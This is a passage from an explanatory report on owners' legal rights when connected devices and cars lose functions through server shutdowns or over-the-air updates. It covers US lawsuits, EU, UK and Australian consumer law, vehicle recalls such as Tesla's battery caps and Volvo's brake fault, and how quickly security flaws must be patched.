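A similar case in the same federal district has got further. Meta launched the Portal, a video-calling screen, in 2018, announced in 2022 that it would discontinue the device, and began phasing it out in 2023. Buyers sued in *Shipley v. Meta Platforms* after the device lost major apps. At a hearing in October 2025, the judge said that stripping the devices of their functions "seems wrong" but still leaned towards dismissing the suit (Eslinger, 2025, *Meta Beats False Ad Suit Over Bricked Devices, For Now*).

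That December, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims because Meta's statements had not been false when people bought the device, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sheds Bulk of Consumer Suit Over Portal Device ‘Bricking’* (2025). This difficulty recurs with shutdowns because a company may truthfully advertise video calls and decide only years later to end them. Mealey's reported in *Class Claims Over Meta Portal’s Unfair Obsolescence Partly Dismissed By Judge* (2025) that Orrick let the buyers go ahead with a claim that the removal itself was unfair.

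The buyers amended their complaint, and in July 2026 the unfairness claim survived again, this time along with a claim that Meta had breached its implied duty of good faith (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Dismiss Claims Against Meta For Making ‘Portal’ Products Obsolete*, 2026). The court dismissed the other claims but allowed the buyers to try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Decision Over Discontinuation of Device Features* (2026) notes that it didn't matter at this stage that Meta had removed the functions after the warranty ended. It also notes that calling a feature "built-in" could plausibly suggest to a reasonable buyer that it was permanent, even if the small print stated that functions might change.

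The Nest complaint includes both claims that survived in *Shipley*. Its facts are harder, however, because Portal buyers lost their apps at most about five years after the product launched.

Amazon faces a different complaint over old Fire TV Sticks, which plug into a television and stream video. According to BGR's *Your Old Amazon Fire Stick Might Be Involved In This New Lawsuit*, Bill Merewhuader sued in Los Angeles Superior Court over the first two generations, released in 2014 and 2016. The suit alleges that Amazon limited critical updates until the sticks were "nearly inoperable", despite advertising "instant" content. Like Tsourdinis, Merewhuader argues that the company acted unfairly, concealed its power to remove functions and breached the duty of good faith, and his allegations are also unproven.

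The Fire TV case will probably be harder to prove than the Google case. Google announced a date and named the features that would go, so nobody needs an expert to establish that it removed them. A streaming stick can slow down because Amazon neglected it, but also because Netflix and other companies wrote heavier apps for newer hardware, and Merewhuader has to separate these causes. Amazon ended support for its oldest Kindles more gently. In May 2026 it stopped supporting models released before 2012, but the books already on them remained.

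### Directive 2019/770: changes to digital services

European buyers can rely on two directives that have applied since January 2022. Directive 2019/770 covers digital content and services that people buy separately, such as a music subscription or online storage. Directive 2019/771 covers goods, including "goods with digital elements", which are products that can't perform their functions without the software or digital service they contain or connect to. If that software or service was part of the sale, the goods directive covers it too, even if another company runs the server. In case of doubt, the law presumes it was part of the sale.

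Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 sets conditions for changing a digital service during the contract, beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, meaning in line with the contract and with what a consumer may reasonably expect. Suppose a family pays €60 a year to store 30 days of video from a security camera under a separate contract, and the company wants to cut that to three days. It has to go through these steps:

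1. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
2. The company can't charge the family anything extra for the change.
3. It must explain the change clearly.
4. If the change harms the family's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also write to them reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an e-mail. The message must cover what will change, when, and their right to end the contract.
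5. Unless the company lets the family keep 30-day storage at no extra cost, they then have 30 days to leave free of charge, counting from the message or the change, whichever is later.
6. If they leave with five months of the year remaining, they get back 5/12 of €60, or €25.

Step 1 matters because a clause that reserves the right to change anything at any time gives no reason for the change. Under the preamble, valid reasons include adapting to new technology or to a larger number of users.

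Article 19 deals with changing a service, but it's less clear how it applies to ending one. If the contract promised storage until a certain date, ending the storage early is a failure to supply what the family paid for. If the contract had no end date, national law mostly decides when the company may terminate it.

### Directive 2019/771: goods with built-in software

The goods directive makes the *seller* responsible if the goods, including their software, don't conform. Buyers may expect the functions that are normal for that type of product, taking into account what the seller and the manufacturer said in public, including in advertisements. Unlike Article 19, the directive doesn't require a valid reason for a change, advance warning or a chance to leave.

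The seller must also make sure buyers learn of and receive the updates needed to keep the product in conformity. According to the preamble, if an update makes the product worse, the seller should correct the problem. A buyer who doesn't install a necessary update within a reasonable time can lose the right to complain about its absence, but only if the seller explained the consequences of skipping it and the installation instructions were adequate.

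How long the seller's obligations last depends on the contract. For an ordinary defect, the seller is liable if the defect existed at delivery and becomes apparent within two years. When the sale includes a continuing digital service, such as speech processing, the seller is also liable for faults in the service that arise during those two years. If the contract provides for a longer period of service, the seller is liable for that whole period. For software supplied once, the duty to provide updates lasts as long as a buyer may reasonably expect, which can be more than two years, particularly for security updates.

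The buyer first asks for repair or replacement. If the seller can't or won't provide either within a reasonable time, the buyer can have the price reduced or, unless the problem is minor, return the product for a refund. The seller may try to recover its costs from whichever company in the supply chain caused the problem.

The manufacturer decides to switch off a server, but under this directive the buyer's claim is normally against the shop, which had no part in the decision. Buyers can claim directly from a manufacturer that gave its own guarantee of durability, but few manufacturers would think to cover a server in one. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, though, a solvent shop is still liable for the product. Someone who bought directly from the manufacturer, as many people do with robots from start-ups, has nobody else to claim against.

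The case of Futurehome, a Norwegian maker of smart home hubs, illustrates the gap between the directives. After Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owner introduced a fee of $117 a year for about 30,000 existing customers, and an update disabled local functions on hubs whose owners didn't pay, Fight to Repair reported. Article 19, which forbids changes that cost the consumer extra, wouldn't apply for a buyer in an EU country, because a hub sold with its software is a good with digital elements. The buyer could complain to the shop that the hub no longer conformed, but a buyer of an older hub might have no claim under either directive.

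### An €800 robot that stops talking

Suppose someone in the EU buys a home robot from an online shop for €800. The shop advertised that the robot could hold a conversation, play music and patrol the house. Just over three years later, the manufacturer shuts down the speech server. The robot still patrols and plays music, but it can no longer talk or take spoken commands.

Speech was part of the sale and the robot can't perform that function without the server, so the goods directive applies. Losing it is hardly minor. The outcome then depends on what the buyer agreed to:

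| Terms of the purchase | Position after three years |
|---|---|
| Speech included, with no period stated | The shop's minimum two-year liability has ended; the buyer needs a longer period under national law |
| Speech included for five years | The shop is still liable |
| Speech under a separate subscription with the manufacturer | The buyer can recover prepaid fees, but not the price of the robot |
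| Five-year durability guarantee from the manufacturer | The manufacturer must repair or replace the robot if the guarantee covers speech |

The buyer in the first row could argue that an advertisement for a talking robot promised speech for the robot's whole life. That is a fair reading, but the directive doesn't define such a period and a shop would dispute it. National law may matter more. Spain and Sweden have three-year periods, which this buyer has just missed. The Netherlands has no fixed limit, and the period depends on how long a product of that kind should last, so a Dutch buyer would have a reasonable case.

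With the five-year promise, the shop can't repair a server it doesn't control, and a replacement robot of the same model would be just as silent. The buyer can therefore move on to money. A price reduction reflects how much less the robot is worth than one that conforms:

reduction = price × (1 − value without speech ÷ value with speech).

If a silent robot is worth a quarter as much as a talking one, the price reduction is €800 × 0.75 = €600. The buyer could instead return the robot for a refund, although national law may let the shop deduct something for the robot's loss of value.

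Manufacturers have most reason to prefer the subscription in the third row. If the buyer had paid €96 for a year of speech and four months remained, they would get €32 back but still own an €800 robot that no longer served its purpose. Even when the same company sells the robot and the subscription in one package, Directive 2019/770 leaves national law to determine whether ending one part affects the other.

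### British and Australian buyers

British law gives the owner of such a robot more time. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods don't conform to the contract if their software doesn't, and software must still be of satisfactory quality and match its description after the company modifies it. The act also requires an online facility that processes a consumer's digital content to remain available for a reasonable time if the contract doesn't set a period. A speech server may well be such a facility, though the drafters probably had online games in mind. Buyers in England and Wales generally have six years to sue, but they still have to prove the breach, and a retailer can reduce a late refund to account for the buyer's use of the goods.

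If the retailer has gone out of business, a British buyer who paid by credit card can often claim from the card company for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. EU law gives some similar protection to buyers who took out a loan tied to the purchase, once they have tried and failed to get a remedy from the seller. Either rule would have been useful to families who were still paying for a Moxie.

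The Australian Consumer Law guarantees that goods are of acceptable quality, which includes being durable, but sets no fixed number of years. After a major failure, the buyer can choose a refund or a replacement if the failure appears within the time one would reasonably expect it to. Buyers can also claim from the manufacturer for the product's reduced value, so a manufacturer that closed the server can't avoid a claim by referring owners to the shop. But courts judge quality as of the date of supply, so an owner would have to argue that the robot was not durable even when sold, because it depended on a server that the company might close after three years.

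### Four duties at the end of support

Contract law deals with a shutdown after it has happened, but campaigners want manufacturers to plan for it earlier, and some begin with disclosure. Fight to Repair's publisher, the Secure Resilient Future Foundation, joined Consumer Reports and two other groups in drafting a model US law that would require companies to state how long they will support a connected product. Disclosure would cost companies little, and it would be useful because FTC staff could rarely find such a date. But a company that states a date in good faith, as Embodied presumably would have, may still be unable to keep its servers running until then.

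**Minimum support periods.** Aaron proposes a minimum period of support after a company discontinues a robot. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of support, or less for products with a shorter expected life. But that support means handling vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer could comply and still switch off a feature. A duty to keep functions running would cost much more for some products than for others. At Moxie Robots' annual price, five years of service comes to $1,740, more than twice what families originally paid for the robot. The cost of providing the service may differ from that price, but a legal minimum would clearly make talking robots more expensive or push companies towards subscriptions. For a thermostat that exchanges a few numbers with a server, five or even ten years seems a modest demand.

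A refund that shrinks over time would be fairer than a full refund or none. If the €800 robot should last eight years and stops working after three, the owner would get back €500 for the five lost years. The refund would be smaller if the robot lost only its speech. This would make companies such as Google and Meta weigh the owners' loss before ending support. It wouldn't help owners if the company went bankrupt, unless the company had set money aside. The EU already requires travel companies to insure or otherwise secure customers' payments for package holidays against insolvency, and lawmakers could copy that for devices that can't work without a server. The insurance would be expensive for a start-up because its customers are at greater risk.

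**Local operation.** Louis Rossmann, a repair campaigner quoted by Fight to Repair, wants connected devices to accept commands over the home network, without the manufacturer's servers. This would have saved most of what the Nest owners lost, since a phone in the same house could still set the temperature. Control from elsewhere would need extra equipment. Local operation would also prevent changes like Echelon's 2025 update, which made its exercise bikes and rowing machines require an internet connection even for basic workouts that used to run offline. Conversation is harder to provide locally, because a small robot may not have the computing power for a good language model. A sensible rule would cover the functions that the device's own hardware can handle. The drawback is that a device that accepts local commands but no longer gets updates may be an easy target for anyone who gets into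 the network.

**Release of software at closure.** Aaron also suggests software escrow, in which an independent company holds the source code, documentation and tools, and releases them if the manufacturer fails. Businesses often insist on escrow when they buy important software. Escrow would have spared Moxie's owners from relying on the goodwill of former engineers. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act encourages manufacturers to consider releasing source code when support ends, but doesn't require it.

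Code in escrow wouldn't be enough by itself, because a device that accepts only signed software and connects only to its manufacturer's address won't connect to a volunteer's server. Embodied had to change the robots themselves before it closed, and could do so only because its servers stayed on several weeks longer than it first expected. Escrow would therefore need to include a signed update that lets the device connect to other servers, and a way to install it without the company. Creditors may object to giving away code they could sell, and the manufacturer may not own all of it. Both problems are easier to settle before the first device is sold than during a bankruptcy.

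Schools and clinics with technical staff would gain most from released software. Most families couldn't set up a server from source code without help from a volunteer or a small company. A basic offline mode that works from the day of purchase is safer for them, because it doesn't depend on what a failing company manages to do in its last weeks.

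## Safety recalls delivered by software: when cars are changed to remove a hazard

When a company closes the server that a robot depends on, the owner has a contract claim at best. Car owners have more protection against safety defects, because the law requires the manufacturer to announce the defect and fix it for free. This is called a recall, and the fix is increasingly an OTA update. The update saves the owner a trip to the workshop, but it may also reduce range or charging speed, or remove a feature the owner liked.

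### How a US recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces recall law in the United States. A recall begins when the carmaker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out what the carmaker must then do:

1. It files a report that identifies the vehicles, the safety problem and the planned remedy. The deadline is five working days after it knew, or should have known, of the defect.
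2. It writes to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and then a second one when it is.
3. It provides the remedy free of charge.
4. It tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has fixed, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

These duties are the same whether the remedy is a new part or new software. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) states that the agency expects a recall report whenever an OTA update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". A carmaker can't avoid a recall by describing such an update as an improvement. However, the carmaker is the first to judge whether there is a defect. *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* (Raviv, 2025) advises companies to develop a detailed process for making that judgement, since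 a wrong answer can lead to investigations and penalties.

Federal law requires the carmaker to offer the remedy but doesn't require a private owner to accept it. Other countries can be stricter. In Germany, the authorities can take a car off the road if its owner ignores a recall for a serious hazard.

An American owner can decline a workshop recall by never booking the appointment. With an over-the-air recall, the choice depends on how the carmaker designed the update. If the update requires confirmation, the owner can keep postponing it, though doing so may affect the warranty, as with General Motors' 45-day condition. The carmaker may also install the update without asking, or change something on its own servers. The recall rules don't require the owner's consent in any of these cases.

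### How many recalled cars get fixed

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counted 4.4 million vehicles in 2025 recalls that carmakers remedied wholly or partly by OTA update, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. The 2024 figure was 6.8 million, or 23%, and most of those were Teslas.

The agency doesn't publish a separate completion rate for OTA recalls, so the best available comparison sets one well-documented OTA recall against broader averages.

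| Recalls | Vehicles fixed |
|---|---|
| All US vehicle recalls from 2024 | 73.4% on average |
| Light vehicles from major carmakers, 2010–2022, after five quarters | 61% |
| Light vehicles, remedy available within 60 days | about 80% |
| Light vehicles, remedy available only after a year | about 50% |
| Volvo's 2025 brake recall, by OTA update or at a dealer | 99.3% |

The 73.4% figure is probably too high for 2024, because it excludes recalls with fewer than five quarters of reports unless they had already reached 100%. The Volvo figure comes from *Loss of brake function* (2025), a web page that republishes NHTSA data. It implies that about 80 of 11,469 cars were left unrepaired.

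OTA delivery surely explains part of that gap, since it removes the wait for parts and the visit to the workshop. But Volvo's owners also had fairly new cars and a warning that their brakes might fail. Age matters a great deal, as carmakers fixed 84% of vehicles in recalls where the oldest car was no more than three years old, against 63% and 34% in the two older groups. NHTSA's table gives the 34% rate to the middle group, aged four to nine, but its figures for individual model years suggest that the labels of the two older groups were swapped. NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls.

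A high completion rate doesn't prove the remedy works. NHTSA counts every recall with an OTA remedy as high-risk for monitoring, as it does recalls involving airbags or school buses.

### Tesla's 2019 battery limits

Between late March and mid-May 2019, three Teslas caught fire in mainland China and Hong Kong without having crashed. NHTSA described two of the fires in detail. On 21 April, a 2014 Model S burned in a Shanghai garage about 75 minutes after fast charging to 96%. On 12 May, a 2015 Model S in Hong Kong caught fire 74 minutes after charging to the same level. Fast charging made up 78% of the Shanghai car's charging history and 94% of the Hong Kong car's. The Hong Kong car had displayed a service warning before the fire, but the service centre did not consider it urgent and booked the repair for what turned out to be the week after the fire.

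Tesla never found a root cause, but it suspected a rare kind of short circuit inside a battery cell. Heavy use of fast charging can make such short circuits more likely. In a hot, fully charged battery with the cooling switched off, a failing cell may overheat the cells around it.

In May 2019, Tesla changed fast charging and cooling on every Model S. An update on 15 May also gave some older cars, 61,781 of them in the United States, software that could cap the battery's maximum voltage. The software applied the cap only to cars with a history of frequent fast charging, and by August 2021 it had capped about 2,062 American cars, or 3%. A battery that can't reach its full voltage stores less energy, so those cars lost range. Lawyers for the owners put the typical loss at 25 to 30 miles and the worst at about 50. According to Green Car Reports, capacity was down 10% for about three months and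 then 7% for another seven months.

Tesla told Electrek that the update would "protect the battery and improve battery longevity" and that only a small percentage of owners had lost range. Owners wanted to know why their batteries suddenly needed protection. Many couldn't tell whether Tesla had limited their cars. Of 52 owners of these older cars who complained to NHTSA about lost range, only 30 had cars with an active cap. The other 22 may have noticed ordinary ageing or one of the other changes, and Tesla could have told them which with a message on the car's screen.

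Some owners kept their cars off Wi-Fi to avoid further updates. This made sense if Tesla had not yet limited the battery's voltage, but it could leave an already limited car worse off. An update in August 2019 restored some of the lost voltage. Updates that November and December added a check designed to find the suspected short circuits months before they became dangerous, and in March 2020 Tesla began returning batteries to full voltage as people drove. Anyone who refused every update after May kept the reduced range and missed the better safety check. But no owner could have known in the summer of 2019 that Tesla would reverse the limit.

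### Why the regulator declined to investigate

In September 2019, Edward Chen, a lawyer for some of the owners, asked NHTSA to open a defect investigation. He alleged that Tesla was using updates to "mask and cover-up" a dangerous battery problem and should have issued a recall. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla had called the software a precaution.

NHTSA denied the request after a two-year review. It had found no American fire that followed fast charging, and no such fire anywhere since May 2019. Of the three other fires that Chen cited, two had started outside the battery and the third involved a car with no history of fast charging. Heavy fast charging was also much more common in China. China had about 6% as many of these cars as the United States, but 51% more cars that relied on fast charging for at least 80% of their charging. By August 2021, Tesla had restored full voltage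 to about 80% of the cars it had limited and brought almost all the rest to at least 93% of maximum voltage.

The lack of American fires before the update supports NHTSA's decision. The lack of fires afterwards is weaker evidence, because it would be expected whether there had never been a defect or the update had fixed one. By treating it as a reason not to investigate, NHTSA in effect allowed a successful repair to count as evidence that no recall was needed. The agency left itself free to act if new information emerged.

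### $625 in America, 50,000 kroner in Norway

American owners had sued in August 2019. Tesla agreed in 2021 to pay $1.5 million, which gave the owners of 1,743 cars about $625 each. By then, according to court filings reported by NBC DFW, 1,552 cars had their full voltage back and 57 had new batteries. Tesla also agreed to maintain software that would notify owners whose cars were still under warranty if their batteries might need repair. This gave them some of the notice they had lacked in 2019. Disputes over Tesla's battery updates continued in *Bui-Ford v. Tesla*.

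In Norway, 118 owners sued Tesla for reducing the charging speed of Model S cars built from 2013 to 2015 with an 85 kWh battery. They won an early decision in 2021 worth about $14,000 each. Tesla admitted making the changes but denied owing anything for them, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Pay $14,000 To Owners In Norway For Charging, Range Drop*. Owners there still reported slow charging after Tesla restored their range.

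The Borgarting Court of Appeal heard four of the claims as test cases and in September 2024 awarded each owner 50,000 kroner, about €4,300. Tesla argued that slower charging made the batteries safer and longer-lasting. According to electrive's *Tesla has to pay up for throttling the charging speed* (2024), the court held that charging speed was one of the car's "central features" and that Tesla could not reduce it after the sale. Drive Tesla Canada's *Appeals court orders Tesla to pay compensation for manipulating Model S charging* added that Tesla had explicitly advertised the speed. Tesla also had to pay 4.8 million kroner in legal costs, 24 times the four owners' combined award.

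Both sides had apparently agreed that the result would apply to the other owners, but Tesla then refused to pay them. The owners went back to court and won again. In April 2026, the Supreme Court rejected Tesla's last appeal, so the company must pay 115 owners a total of 5.75 million kroner, according to electrive's *Tesla must compensate Model S owners in Norway* (2026).

The Norwegian owners probably received more partly because their loss lasted longer. They also had a simpler case, since they only had to prove that their cars no longer charged as advertised, not that the batteries were dangerous or that Tesla had hidden anything. A carmaker may owe customers money for what they lost through an update even if it had a good safety reason for making the change.

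### What a recall would have added

A recall would have given the 2,062 American owners a letter that described the hazard, a public report with a chronology, and an entry in NHTSA's online search tool that a later buyer could check. The owners could then have decided whether to park outside or fast charge less often. Instead, they got a short statement about battery longevity. In that sense, a safety change made outside a recall deprives owners of notice.

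It's less clear that the owners lost a remedy. US law lets a carmaker choose whether to repair a defective vehicle, replace it, or refund its price less depreciation. Tesla could have offered the voltage cap as the repair, and a recall would not automatically have entitled owners to compensation for the lost range.

A recall keeps the regulator involved if the first repair fails. After some Chevrolet Bolts caught fire, General Motors issued a recall in November 2020 and temporarily limited the cars to 90% of a full charge. More fires followed, some in cars that had already received a software remedy, and in 2021 the company agreed to replace battery modules.

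Tesla's position was defensible because a carmaker that suspects a hazard but can't find a defect has nothing definite to report, and people could die while it waits for proof. But the law could require notice for precautionary updates without calling them recalls. It could require a carmaker that reduces range, power or charging speed for safety reasons to tell each affected owner and NHTSA what it suspects, what it has changed and when it will review the limit.

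Owners outside a recall also have to work out for themselves what an update has done. In July 2026, Carscoops reported that warnings filled the display of Asher Koreman's 2021 Volkswagen Jetta immediately after an OTA update, and that the car lost its lane-departure and reversing alerts. The dealer blamed an existing fault and, because the warranty had run out, quoted about $200 for diagnosis and $1,400 for the repair. Koreman accepted that the timing might be a coincidence. Volkswagen could find out much more easily than a driver, but it declined to discuss the case.

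### The recall that ended Tesla's rolling stops

Owners have a much weaker objection when the behaviour they lose was illegal and dangerous to other people. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software. The function let cars pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had it switched on, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

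American traffic laws require drivers to stop at stop signs, but a Tesla function let cars roll through them slowly. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function by OTA update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said there was no safety issue because the cars moved slowly and only when the way was clear. Many human drivers do the same, but a driver can't consent to the risk on behalf of a pedestrian whom the car's cameras miss.

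A battery fire in a shared garage also endangers other people, so Tesla was entitled to act quickly in 2019 too. But those owners lost range and fast charging, which were legal and which they had paid for. They had a fair claim to an explanation and perhaps to money, whereas nobody can reasonably claim compensation for losing the ability to run a stop sign.

The rolling-stop recall also showed that the rules on notice fit software badly. Tesla planned to start sending the update in early February but had until 28 March to post the letters, so some owners would learn the legal reason for the change weeks after it happened. A required message on the car's screen before installation would be cheap and far more useful than a letter.

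### Updates that created hazards

Safety is the main argument for installing updates quickly, but an update can introduce a defect into a car that was working properly. Defects introduced by updates led to two recalls in 2025.

In spring 2025, Volvo used an OTA update to fix rear-view cameras that failed while cars were reversing. The update also carried a fault in the brake software, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traced to version 3.5.14, released on 25 April. If a driver coasted downhill for more than about a minute and a half in a mode that slows the car without the brake pedal, the brakes could then fail completely and without warning when the driver pressed the pedal.

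Volvo received the first report on 13 May but did not reproduce the fault until 11 June. It alerted owners the next day and released a software remedy on 16 June, according to the amended recall report. By then it knew of three related accidents, none with injuries. The recall covered 11,469 cars in the United States. On 15 July about 1,000 of them still lacked the fix, and NHTSA publicly urged their owners to install it immediately. Volvo Car USA's *Important Safety Recall* (2025), the formal letter to owners, is also dated 15 July, a month after the remedy became available.

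The recall covered only cars that had downloaded the faulty software, so the owners at risk of losing their brakes were those who had responded promptly to the camera recall, as Volvo and NHTSA had asked. A staged rollout might have limited the damage, but the first report took 18 days to arrive, so Volvo would have had to wait a long time between groups of cars.

In October 2025, Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids began losing power while driving after an over-the-air update. The update could disrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the processor that controls the hybrid system, causing the processor to reset. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles. The first records of the problem date from 10 October. Four days later, NHTSA telephoned the manufacturer, FCA US, about more than 200 complaints, and by 17 October the company had filed the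 recall. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

FCA first stopped the loss of power by changing its "backend policy", apparently on its own servers. The change clearly benefited owners, although it was made without their consent and required no installation. But it was only an interim measure. Owners received letters about the risk in November, and in February 2026 NHTSA still listed the recall as having no available remedy.

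OTA recalls repair millions of cars a year, so neither case shows that updates do more harm than good. Both do weaken the claim that an owner who waits a few days to install an update is always reckless. Waiting is dangerous when the update fixes a known brake failure, but when it only adds features, it can be sensible to let other people find the faults first.

### China's filing and recall rules

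Since November 2020, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has required carmakers to register over-the-air updates before sending them. If an update is meant to remove a defect, the carmaker must also file a recall plan, as it would for a mechanical repair. If the update fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, the carmaker must carry out another recall. A carmaker that conceals a defect can be fined between 1% and 10% of the value of the affected cars.

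In February 2025, SAMR and the industry ministry brought vehicle approval, recalls and OTA updates under a joint notice with tighter filing requirements. The confirmation rule in GB 44496-2024 has applied since January 2026 and, as written, lets a driver in China refuse even an update that carries out a recall. The Chinese system therefore gives the state more control over what carmakers send, and drivers more control over what they install, than American law does.

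SAMR has also used a recall to give drivers a choice back. Teslas slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, because the motor recovers energy, and Tesla had stopped offering a weaker setting for this braking on newer cars. In May 2023, SAMR announced a recall of about 1.1 million Teslas because drivers could not choose the braking strength, which might make them more likely to press the wrong pedal. The OTA remedy added the choice and a warning for drivers who press the accelerator hard for a long time.

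Under the system NHTSA described in 2021, Tesla did not have to register its battery limits before sending them to cars. China would have required it to, but an owner would not necessarily learn from a filing with the regulator why a car had lost 30 miles of range.

### Who pays for injuries under the EU's new liability law

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of private data, but not damage to the defective product itself. The Tesla owners therefore could not have used it to claim for lost range, or Koreman for the cost of repairing the Jetta.

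Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control. If a car sold in 2027 received an update like Volvo's and hit a cyclist in 2029, the carmaker could not escape liability by showing that the brakes had worked before the update. The cyclist would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court could order the company to disclose evidence and could presume a defect if the car had obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

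A manufacturer is also liable if its product becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary safety update, provided that supplying it was within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't create a separate duty to issue updates, so a company can stop supporting an old car, but it may then have to pay if somebody gets hurt. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

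According to the preamble, manufacturers should not be liable for a missing update that they supplied but the owner failed to install. This doesn't excuse a defect the product already had. Suppose a car leaves the factory with faulty brake software, and the owner ignores the carmaker's fix for six months and then crashes. The carmaker remains liable for the original defect, but a court may reduce or refuse a negligent owner's compensation. A 40% reduction, for example, would cut damages of €20,000 to €12,000. A blameless pedestrian injured in the same crash could claim full compensation from the carmaker, which might then try to recover part of it from the owner.

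Whether an owner was negligent should depend heavily on what the notice said. Owners have little excuse for dismissing a message that the brakes might fail, but a good excuse for postponing an update described only as "bug fixes and improvements". A carmaker that writes vague release notes may therefore end up paying more.

If a carmaker sends the same faulty update to two cars in 2028, one sold in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, the starting date puts the first car under the old directive and the second under the new one. An injured person could argue that the update is itself a product placed on the market in 2028, since the new directive counts software as a product. No court has yet had the chance to rule on that argument.

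## How quickly security flaws must be patched, and how much owner control that leaves

A security flaw, unlike a brake fault, can become more dangerous once a fix is released, because attackers study the fix and then attack devices that don't have it yet. This is the main reason for installing security updates automatically, without waiting for each owner to agree. But some flaws are much more urgent than others, and updates can cause damage too.

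### How a fix helps attackers

An attacker can compare the new version of the software with the old one to see roughly where the flaw was, work out how to trigger it, and then search the internet for devices that still run the old version. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyse released fixes than to look for unknown flaws, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. One group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's business software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it by the seventh day.

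Owners who refuse a fix may also put other people at risk. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders and used them to knock popular websites offline. Mirai guessed factory-set passwords, so patching software flaws would not have been enough to stop it. But some of its successors do exploit such flaws. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes one, Mukashi, that broke into network storage drives made by Zyxel, and recommends that connected devices update themselves automatically. According to the preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, attackers can use even an unimportant device to enter a network and reach other devices.

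People who favour strong consent rules can accept this argument. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* criticised several parts of the proposal for protecting users too little, but recommended an exception for necessary security updates.

The danger to others from refusing a security update depends on the flaw. If attackers can exploit it over the internet, they can take over thousands of routers. If they need physical access to a device, such as a phone, its owner bears most of the risk, and other people have less reason to object to a refusal.

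### How soon attacks begin

Published estimates of how soon attackers exploit a flaw range from a week before disclosure to almost three months after it, because they measure different things. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, put the average for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attackers routinely used flaws before a patch existed or the public knew about them, according to PT Security's *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.

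*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used a broader list kept by the security company VulnCheck, where the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may not have become that much faster, however. If researchers publish many more flaws, that alone can lower the median, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are then recent.

Garrity also found that for 23% of the flaws newly exploited in those six months, attacks had begun by the day of publication. Even an instant update would have come too late for the first victims, but it could still protect everyone the attackers had not reached. Attacks can also speed up suddenly when someone publishes working attack code. According to CrowdStrike figures reported in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), 88% of attacks that used such code began within 48 hours of its release.

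Organisations that install patches themselves are much slower than this. Their median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported by Tenable (2026).

### The surge of flaws found with AI

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that catalogue security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck believes researchers used AI to find most of them. Cornelißen reported that attackers were known to have used 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4%.

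VulnCheck calculates this percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including ones published earlier, by the number published in the same period, so it isn't quite the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. Attackers may also exploit some of this year's flaws later. So far, they have not favoured flaws found with AI. They had used 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity tracked, or 1.3%.

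*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 a month before June. Nobody at home can assess that many, which is a good reason to automate the work. But attackers had used only one of the flaws by the time of the release, so most of the fixes could probably have waited a few days without much harm.

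The number of flaws that attackers exploit is still rising, though more slowly than the number published. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. In the first half of the year, Garrity saw no increase in flaws exploited within a month of publication. But VulnCheck's list grew by 495 in those six months, and Cornelißen's figure implies almost 870 more by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted both the same way, the monthly pace more than doubled after June.

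Most of these figures are not about consumer devices. A third of the newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in software for running websites, though the list also includes home routers from Netgear, D-Link, Linksys and other brands.

### What a default setting achieved for Sophos

In September 2022, the security company Sophos (2022) disclosed a serious flaw in its firewalls, devices that control the traffic between a network and the internet. Customers could fix it by upgrading the firewall's software to a new version or through a hotfix, a small repair that the firewall installed by itself unless an administrator had turned off automatic installation.

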